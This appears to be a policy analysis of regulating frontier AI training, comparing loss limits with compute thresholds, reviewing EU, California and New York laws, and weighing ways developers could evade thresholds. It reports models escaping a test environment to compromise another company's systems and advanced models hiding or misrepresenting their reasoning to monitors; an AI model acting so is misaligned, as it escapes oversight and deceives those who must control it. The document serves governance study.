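Changes with an innocent explanation would be harder to judge. A company might switch to an unusual tokenizer, or train models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps. It might add data that raises the loss on the test text in a way that further training cannot easily undo. Any of these could be a sincere attempt to build a better model, so it might be unclear whether they count as gaming.

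Kaplan compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which companies could also manipulate, but at greater cost. This is likely because the index scores finished models on the kinds of tasks customers pay for. The index also includes gains from reinforcement learning, which loss misses. Kaplan also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

An index of this kind comes late for oversight during training, however, while the loss is available throughout the run. A developer could stop a run when its loss reached the limit, or plan a smaller run from the start. Planning would need some margin, because forecasts of a large model's loss have typically been off by about 1%. At a loss of 0.70, that is 0.007, or about a third of the width of Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 window.

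### What developers would do under a limit

Kaplan expects that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would scale up reinforcement learning instead, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". One reason to think so is that Jose and Stastny saw broader misalignment in models that had learned to cheat. Kaplan presents results in which models did worse on alignment tests, but calls them only suggestive. Mowshowitz thinks Kaplan takes these scores too literally, though he agrees that more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse.

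Companies would also keep improving their pretraining methods while the limit kept them from using the results. If a limit held loss at 0.76 for a year while research continued at the pace METR measured for 2026, a company could train a model with a loss of about 0.60 once the limit ended, passing straight through the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang. Someone could leak or steal the unused methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly.

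Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, because the delay gives more time for safety research. An overhang would outweigh that benefit only if the later burst of progress did enough extra harm. Companies could also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would support the limit much more strongly if the agreement also restricted the development of new pretraining methods, and they mention shifting computing power away from capabilities research as an alternative.

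Choosing the size of the steps is difficult because nobody knows how low loss can go. On OpenAI's test code, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 17% of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.40, but 55% if it is 0.65. Equal steps in loss could therefore correspond to increasingly large steps in ability as models approach the minimum.

Larsen and colleagues are not very worried by this, or by the lack of a clear link between a given loss and a particular danger. They think companies should slow down now, because neither the companies' safeguards nor society is ready for AI that improves itself, so the first limit could be the current level. Someone who doubts the need to slow down now would need evidence that crossing a particular loss is dangerous, and nobody has such a forecast yet. Larsen and colleagues' support also assumes that a reasonable third party would judge compliance,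 and Pachocki did not propose one.

Despite his objections, Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee, pointed out in response to Pachocki that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better training method lowers the loss reached with a given number of operations, so counting operations alone misses the improvement.

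## Training compute as a legal trigger

Laws in the European Union, California and New York single out models whose training compute exceeds a set number of operations, though Kaplan may be right that loss tracks capability better than compute does.

The main advantage of using training compute as a legal trigger is that a developer can estimate it before a run begins. The developer has good reason to get the estimate right, because the run will cost millions of dollars. Before the run, loss can only be forecast, and there is no model to test. During the run, the developer can count the operations as the chips carry them out.

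Outsiders can also check the count, because large runs are hard to hide. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at its full rated speed. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would therefore take 10,000 of these chips a year at that speed, and longer in practice, since real runs never reach it. A company that rents out that many chips knows how long they ran, and it can report this without seeing the customer's data or weights.

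### A first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds while conceding that compute is a very crude measure of risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and every link is loose. Suppose each of the three correlations were 0.9 and nothing else connected the quantities. Compute would then have a correlation of 0.73 with risk and account for only about half of the variation in it. (These figures are invented, and the last link is especially hard to measure, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.)

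They conclude that a threshold should do little more than decide which models get a closer look. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the law requires. Compute alone can justify a few precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, if the developer may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society, without presuming that every such platform is harmful.

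A threshold also spares small developers the expense of testing. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of $10^{25}$ operations cost about $7 million, and for $10^{26}$ about $70 million. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that critics overlook this advantage. If regulators measured danger directly, without first filtering by compute, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford them.

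A compute threshold misses dangerous models that need little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool. Researchers reversed its goal to search for poisons, and it proposed tens of thousands of molecules in less than six hours. Some were known biochemical agents, and others were new compounds predicted to be at least as deadly. A much lower threshold for biology or chemistry might cover such tools, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that it would work. Specialized biological models take about a hundredth of the compute of general ones, so the rule would cover a great many developers, and data quality matters more to what these models can do.

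### Which duties begin before release

The table covers five laws or orders and one voluntary agreement. Two of the six never took effect or no longer apply, but they show how differently lawmakers have used nearly the same compute threshold.

| Instrument | Trigger | Duties before or during training | Duties only at release or later | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce serious risks; secure the model | Documentation for companies that build on the model | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
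| US Executive Order 14110 | More than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for mainly biological data | Report planned and current training, security of the weights and results of safety tests | None tied to release | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million | Safety plan, cybersecurity and a means of full shutdown before training starts | Tests for severe harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Vetoed in September 2024 |
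| California SB 53 | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Published safety framework; summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Transparency report on each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than $10^{26}$ operations | Registration; published safety framework; incident reports | Transparency report on each new model | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
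| White House accord | No number; "frontier models" | Internal monitoring of capabilities and alignment | The same monitoring in deployment | Voluntary; first deadline on December 31, 2026 |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know this before training ends because they allocate compute well in advance. The developer may then argue that the model poses no such risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or move the threshold.

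The Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, but the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run. On that reading, a developer has to assess risks and protect the weights during training, before the model is released.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, mainly asked companies for information. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order. SB 1047 went much further and would have barred companies from starting to train a covered model without a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and questioned whether the state should decide which models to regulate based on cost and computation rather than actual risks.

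California and New York then settled on transparency requirements. Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than $10^{26}$ operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers risks from using models internally and the security of unreleased weights.

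SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company promises in its framework to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as Anthropic once did, that promise becomes enforceable, though the company can avoid the obligation by promising less. The law does not itself require tests of a partly trained model, and it cannot stop a training run.

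New York's law uses the same figures for compute and revenue. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the state's public records law does not cover the reports. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Either could happen before release. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adds that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027.

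The accord is the only American instrument still in place that explicitly asks developers to monitor a model's alignment during training. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Nvidia signed it at the White House on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

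In early December the companies agreed on a schedule, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 they are to have an internal team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a first board committee review by then. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

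The federal government's other arrangements cover the release of models. In May 2026, several developers agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI standards center access to models before launch, according to the accounting firm EY. That agreement is also voluntary. No federal law has replaced the executive order's requirement to report training runs.

### What counts toward the total

A compute threshold is clear only if the rule for counting operations is clear. Suppose a company trains a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and later trains it further with another $9 \times 10^{25}$. The training took $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations in total, but neither stage alone crosses a threshold of $10^{26}$.

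In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined how the rules of the time would treat such cases. The executive order did not specify whether later training counted. SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the threshold, so this model would have escaped. The EU adds up all the compute, including that used for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. SB 53, passed after their paper, also adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run.

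Heim and Koessler advised against adding compute from later training stages to the count. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Developers might also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting for every version would take a lot of work while changing the total little. The advice was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on post-training compute staying small relative to pretraining, and developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning.

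Regulators also have to decide who must comply when one company modifies another's model. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024, and no regulator could supervise them all. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifying company takes on a developer's responsibilities only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning toward the threshold starting at 15%.

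They derived the 15% from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. In the data behind that law, the loss varies by about 1% for no identifiable reason, so they treat a 2% drop as the smallest reliable improvement. If loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15, the required increase in compute is

$$0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

or 14.4%, which they round up. For Llama 3's largest model, at $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, their rule would start counting at about $5.7 \times 10^{24}$ and the Commission's at $1.3 \times 10^{25}$.

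However, both rules would miss some large gains in skill. ZGCM-1's mid-training doubled the model's score on competition mathematics with about 14% more tokens, but neither rule would have counted that training if a second company had carried it out.

### How many models are above the thresholds

According to Heim and Koessler, only one model available in the EU had been officially reported to exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP as of July 2024, though outside estimates put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful more above that level. Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above $10^{25}$ in Epoch AI's database at the end of 2024, and none above $10^{26}$. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above $10^{25}$, and it estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, had passed $10^{26}$.

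Those counts are too old to describe December 2026, and they rest largely on estimates because many developers do not publish their training compute. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a company whose largest run in mid-2024 matched Llama 3's would have passed $10^{26}$ about eight months later, so the leading developers have probably all crossed the American threshold. Chip Dispatch expects that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register in New York, although the law names no companies.

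A threshold that no existing model crossed in 2023 thus now covers the current frontier. The EU's threshold was at the frontier when legislators wrote it and now probably covers many models well behind the frontier. Lower thresholds would cover far more models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts over 200 models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and Pistillo and Villalobos put the number of organizations with a model above $10^{24}$ FLOP at just under 40.

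### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Dean Ball, a policy writer, describes a dilemma for lawmakers in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies, so lawmakers will want to raise it. But developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so a higher threshold exempts models as capable as those that originally worried lawmakers. Ball gives the example of GPT-4, whose original version was matched on key benchmarks by models with 8 billion weights eighteen months after its release.

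*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that pace has held since the executive order of October 2023, a model that would have taken $10^{26}$ operations to train then would take about $5 \times 10^{24}$ in December 2026. That is half of the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's.

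Heim and Koessler accept both sides of the dilemma and want regulators to revise thresholds regularly. SB 1047's cost condition would have automated part of this. As compute got cheaper, $100 million would have bought more of it, so the effective threshold would have risen without a new law. The condition did not account for better algorithms. An earlier draft of the bill tried to, by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with $10^{26}$ operations in 2024. But then someone has to predict how well a planned model will perform, which a compute threshold is meant to avoid.

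Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objected more fundamentally in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds depend on predicting which skills appear at which scale better than anyone can. If governments do use compute, she recommends adjusting the threshold as models change and combining it with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, since the laws use them mostly to trigger reports and tests.

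The forecasting evidence supports Hooker's view of prediction, but a compute filter only has to include the models most likely to have new skills, not predict which skills those will be. *Transformer* points out that the most capable language models have consistently been among those trained with the most compute.

How much algorithmic progress matters therefore depends on the law's purpose. To catch a dangerous skill when it first appears, regulators need to watch the largest training runs, and a threshold identifies those fairly well. To control the skill a few years later, when much smaller runs can produce it, they would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered far more developers. Transformer's defense deliberately does not address that problem.

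### Distillation and enlarged models

In distillation, a new model (the student) trains on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), which lets a developer reuse the compute that went into the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could use this to avoid the rules by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a student that took far less compute to train. This would work only if regulators don't check for models that a company uses only internally.

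They propose two fixes. One applies the law to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. The other divides the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces training compute. They estimate this factor at up to about ten, which would lower the American threshold to $10^{25}$ for distilled models.

The factor of ten is the weaker part of the proposal. Some of the evidence for it is that student models were much smaller than their teachers, which does not show that they were equally capable. In the one direct comparison plotted, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. The other evidence comes mostly from agents trained by reinforcement learning, where reusing an earlier agent cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 10 to 15.

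The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this does little to close the loophole because it leaves out the far larger amount used to train the teacher model. If a 405-billion-parameter teacher generates 100 billion tokens, that adds about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to the student's total, or 0.2% of what Meta used to train its model of that size. A rule based on the teacher's training compute would avoid this omission.

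Developers can also enlarge an existing model by adding new weights and continuing to train. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and they suggest lowering the American threshold for such models to $5 \times 10^{25}$, or to $2 \times 10^{25}$ to be cautious.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

A threshold on pretraining compute alone would probably have treated GPT-4o and o1 alike, because they had almost the same pretraining loss, even though their abilities were very different. Ball thinks SB 1047 probably would not have covered the first o1 models, even though its authors wanted to regulate the next generation of AI.

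Heim and Koessler anticipated some of this. They cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggest that regulators might set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations. On the index that Kaplan used, o1 was about a year of typical frontier progress ahead of GPT-4o. Training compute grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms add the equivalent of a doubling every nine months, so a year of progress corresponds to roughly ten times the compute. A single advance in post-training could therefore have used up the whole tenfold margin.

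Counting reinforcement learning toward the total, as California and the EU do, partly fixes the problem, but regulators would have to specify what to count. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes answers, at about two operations per weight for each token, and then trains on them at about six. If the developer trains on only a quarter of what the model writes, each token used for training takes 14 operations per weight, 8 of them for writing. A company that counted only the training step would report less than half of the compute.

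Even a complete count of training compute would leave out the compute that a finished model uses to answer. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences for regulation depend on where this compute is used. If a company uses it internally to produce training data for its next model, a broad definition of training compute can include it. If customers use it to get better answers from a released model, it could undermine regulation based on training compute.

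Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that letting a model use 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, where software can often check the answers, extra compute per request can replace even more training compute. They propose converting the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training compute, so that a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and run with 1,000 times the normal compute would count as one trained with $10^{26}$.

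This would be hard to apply. Their "normal" compute for such a model, about $10^{11}$ operations, is roughly what it uses to write one token, so an ordinary answer of a thousand tokens would already count as a thousandfold increase. A workable rule would need a baseline for whole answers. The developer also cannot know before training how much compute users will use, and nobody can limit it once the weights are published. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that hundreds of models are large enough to need watching under such a rule, though they note that such heavy use is expensive.

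### Training spread over many sites

Ball points out that developers are learning to train one model in several data centers at once, partly because no single site has enough electricity. Splitting a run does not change its total compute, so the developer's legal duties stay the same, but it makes outside checks more difficult because the run is harder for anyone else to notice.

Ball is referring to rules that would require data centers to identify customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. SB 1047 contained such a rule, and the Commerce Department proposed one in 2024. A customer who divided a run of $10^{26}$ operations equally among four companies would use $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ at each, so no company would see a customer above the threshold. Ball argues that people could, in effect, learn from the rule how to avoid it.

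Such a run is difficult in practice because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to billions of weights, and the distance between them causes delays. When Ball wrote, nobody knew whether it would work across data centers with different owners or different kinds of chips. He thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely, and he was not worried that the leading companies would hide their runs.

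Transformer answers that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to lie to the government about it, since it would probably get caught. This is persuasive for the largest runs today, but the cost of a run of any given size is falling. Heim and Koessler report that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost under $20 million by the end of 2028. Many more groups could afford that, including some with less to lose if they were caught lying.

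Regulators could ask data centers to pool their records, or require them to identify customers at a compute level well below the threshold for regulating models. Either would put more ordinary customers under surveillance. Rules that account for distillation and fine-tuning have a different drawback, because they require a regulator to know how a model was made. Electricity use and chip rentals can reveal that a large training run took place, but only the developer's records show whether the model learned from a stronger one.

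## The argument for legal duties during training, premise by premise

Lawmakers who set a compute threshold still have to decide whether developers above it should have duties before they release a model. The argument that they should rests on five premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities form during training.
2. A model can cause harm before its release.
3. Developers or regulators can recognize the danger in time to act.
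4. Few organizations train frontier models, and outsiders can verify what they do.
5. Acting during training is worth what it costs.

Someone who rejects one or two of these five premises can still support a weak duty, such as telling a regulator about a large training run, but a legal limit on training is much harder to defend without all five.

### Dangerous capabilities form during training

A model's weights are random before training, so any skill they contain came from training. But much of what makes a model useful to an attacker may emerge late in training, as the gap in ability between GPT-4o and o1 suggests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, names reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the rapid recent gains. Tools, longer answers and software that coordinates many copies of a model add further capabilities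 after training ends.

This is a good objection to duties that cover only pretraining. It is much weaker against duties that cover all training, because reinforcement learning also changes the weights and usually happens inside the same company. Tools are harder to address, because a developer can give a model good tools before testing it but can't try every tool that users will later build.

Training may also have no clear end. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. If each update raised the model's success rate on a dangerous task by 2% of its current value, someone who looked at each update separately would find nothing worth reporting, but after 28 days the rate would be 74% higher.

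The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is meant to address this. According to Kwon and Casper, it calls for new evaluations when a model's training compute, inference compute or access to tools passes certain thresholds. The developer still judges whether a change is big enough to undermine the earlier safety case.

So the premise holds if "training" means every change to the weights. It is a better argument for duties that continue while a model is in use than for a single check after pretraining.

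### A model can cause harm before its release

Most testing policies call for checking a model shortly before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this timing suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful model can endanger people outside the company before it is released. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could take harmful actions of its own, possibly during training.

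Internal use can also be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, and may let these models change code or launch training runs.

The risk of theft makes training harder to undo than release. If a company withdraws a model from customers or stops using it internally, the risk from that use ends. But once the company has trained the model, it holds weights that someone could steal, even if it never uses the model.

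In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. One of the models was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a duty that began at release would never have applied to it.

AI companies may keep more models internal in future. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then benefit only through specific products, for example in science or mathematics. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could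 slow its releases.

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but employees can still misuse it and thieves can still steal its weights. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must therefore also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

Critics can reply that the law already deals with these harms. Breaking into someone's computers is a crime, companies can be liable for damage they carelessly cause, and developers have a commercial reason to protect weights that are expensive to produce. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) warns that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach is leading regulators toward the wrong fixes.

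Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to understand their training methods, but it works only if a victim sues and the company can pay. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI accountable and worked with it to repair the damage. That may have suited both companies, but it gave no court a reason to examine whether OpenAI had been careful enough. Commercial incentives are also incomplete, because a developer will spend money on security to protect its own investment, while most of the harm from stolen weights could fall on strangers.

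Laws written for AI leave gaps as well. A California Assembly bill analysis defines critical safety incidents much as New York's law does, so theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but not during an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

OpenAI reported the July breach to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not cover future ones. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that never reach the market. Huxiu's commentary argues that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before a market launch. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly,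 because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and most internal models become part of such a system. Even on their reading, companies must submit the most detailed reports only when they put a model on the market.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the question open. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. A regulator might therefore win the argument in court, but a rule that developers can follow in advance would be much better.

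### Someone can recognize the danger in time

This is the weakest of the five premises. Nobody can yet forecast when a large model will gain a skill such as breaking into computer networks, and tests can miss a skill that the model already has. It is unclear whether that favors starting legal duties earlier or giving up on early duties.

Unpredictable timing supports some legal duties better than others. Protecting the weights, recording what models do in tests and telling a regulator about a run make sense no matter when a dangerous skill might appear. The less anyone knows about the timing, the earlier these precautions need to start. But a rule that halts training at a chosen point assumes that the danger lies beyond that point. If skills arrive unpredictably, the rule will stop some harmless runs and come too late for some dangerous ones.

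Testing during a run falls in between. Suppose a dangerous skill appears at a random moment in a 100-day run. A perfect test on the last day finds it 50 days late on average. A poor test that catches the skill only half the time, repeated every ten days, finds it about 15 days late: five days until the next test and ten more for the misses. (This ignores runs that finish before any test catches the skill.)

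The calculation assumes that the chance of success on each test is independent of the other tests. But a model may fail every test for the same reason, such as not yet being able to write commands in the required format, in which case ten tests are no better than one. A law that required frequent tests would therefore also have to specify some elicitation, such as a short fine-tuning before each test.

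A regulator or developer can also watch what a model does instead of testing what it could do, which doesn't require forecasting its capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

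It does need people who notice and respond. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the July breach for several days. Huxiu reports that the company's staff had seen unusual communications by models during tests in May but let the training continue. If that is right, a legal duty to escalate such warnings might have helped more than a better test.

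OpenAI's handling of a later model, Astra, is more encouraging. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company found before release that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. OpenAI also says it monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

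This kind of monitoring may get harder. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people checking. One researcher expects models smarter than their developers to succeed in tricking them. That is a reason to set up monitoring while it still works and to avoid making a law depend on it entirely.

### Training runs are few and verifiable

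*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) contains the most detailed early plan for checking training runs. Shavit compares AI chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The same types of centrifuge can produce fuel for a power plant or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to find out how the owner used them. Likewise, the chips that train a harmless model can train a dangerous one.

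In Shavit's plan, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights it holds in memory. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors then pick chips at random and check that the recorded training would have produced the saved weights. They can do much of this with digital fingerprints of the files, so the developer does not have to hand over trade secrets. Governments also track new chips from the factory so that no one can build up a hidden stock.

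Random checks work because a large run uses many chips. If a forbidden run used a share $f$ of a developer's chips, a random sample of $n$ chips includes at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a training run uses 1% of the chips, inspecting a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run, assuming that every chip keeps an accurate log.

Shavit acknowledged the plan's limits. It did not cover hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Small training runs would go unnoticed, and once someone had trained a forbidden model, nobody could detect copies of it. Shavit presented the plan as a set of problems still to solve.

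Later work has added options but has not yet produced a finished system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check runs that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

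The methods that rely on people could begin soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against someone determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical methods until research on them is much further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists several of these methods as needing research and development. It also reports that nobody has a prototype of a system that requires several parties to jointly approve the start of a training run.

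Researchers have made some progress in using power meters to detect training. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use follows a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control and found that it detected nearly all undisguised training. Over a day, it also detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they could find, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a regulator checking 100 sites daily would investigate about three false alarms a month.

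The result comes from simulated power data, not a real data center, and other computing work with a similar pattern of power use also triggers the alarm. A meter can show that someone is probably training a model, but not what the model is learning. It could therefore support a duty to declare large training runs much better than it could support a rule about dangerous skills.

Concentration is also less secure than it looks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that even small groups of chips could matter if training across many sites improves. Perrigo reports that many people estimate that open models are three to six months behind the frontier. If so, rules that cover only the leading companies would govern a dangerous new capability for a few months before others had it. Those months could still be valuable, for example for fixing software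 flaws that a new model can exploit.

Most of this technology is meant for countries that do not trust each other. If the law allows it, a domestic regulator can demand documents, question employees and punish false statements. Current American laws make little use of these powers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, says that enforcing California's law will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Kwon and Casper add that California and New York receive summaries of the risks from internal use, without the test data behind them. By contrast, American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

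Within one country, the main obstacle to verification is a lack of legal powers, while between rival countries it is still largely technical. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspection could also expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

### Acting during training is worth the cost

The best evidence on delay comes from developers' own precautions. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger security for training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used meaningful amounts of compute. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither statement includes a figure for the cost. Both companies took these steps without a specific law requiring them, so a law that required the same steps would have added little expense or delay for them.

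It might cost their competitors more. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, says smaller companies may find such costs harder to absorb. Another suspicion is that OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, now supports stricter rules partly to protect its lead.

The design of the law matters a lot because the same compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If complying cost $5 million a year, for example, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million, but 25% for one with $20 million. The revenue threshold in California and New York removes much of this problem. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, OpenAI, 2026) argues that a patchwork of differing state laws would divert resources, especially at start-ups. The threshold weakens that argument too, because few start-ups would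 have these duties.

Reporting duties also put secrets at risk. A company that reports how it trains and protects its models gives competitors or thieves something to look for, and a regulator's files are one more place to steal from. METR, which favors more openness, concedes that keeping a model's existence secret provides some protection. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It distinguishes public documents from private reports to regulators, which can tell a government things that a company should not publish.

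A law that applies wherever a model is sold gives developers little reason to move away, because they would still have to comply to keep their customers. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so moving only the training would not avoid it. But a company with a purely internal model has no customers to lose and could move all work on it elsewhere. Relocation is therefore most plausible for the models that a release-based law already misses. It is unclear how many companies would relocate.

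Developers can also avoid a law without moving, by keeping their compute below its threshold. Toner and Fist, policy researchers who held workshops in 2023 on regulating frontier AI, compare this to what happened under the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000. Many people responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. The stricter the duties above the threshold, the more a developer gains from staying below it.

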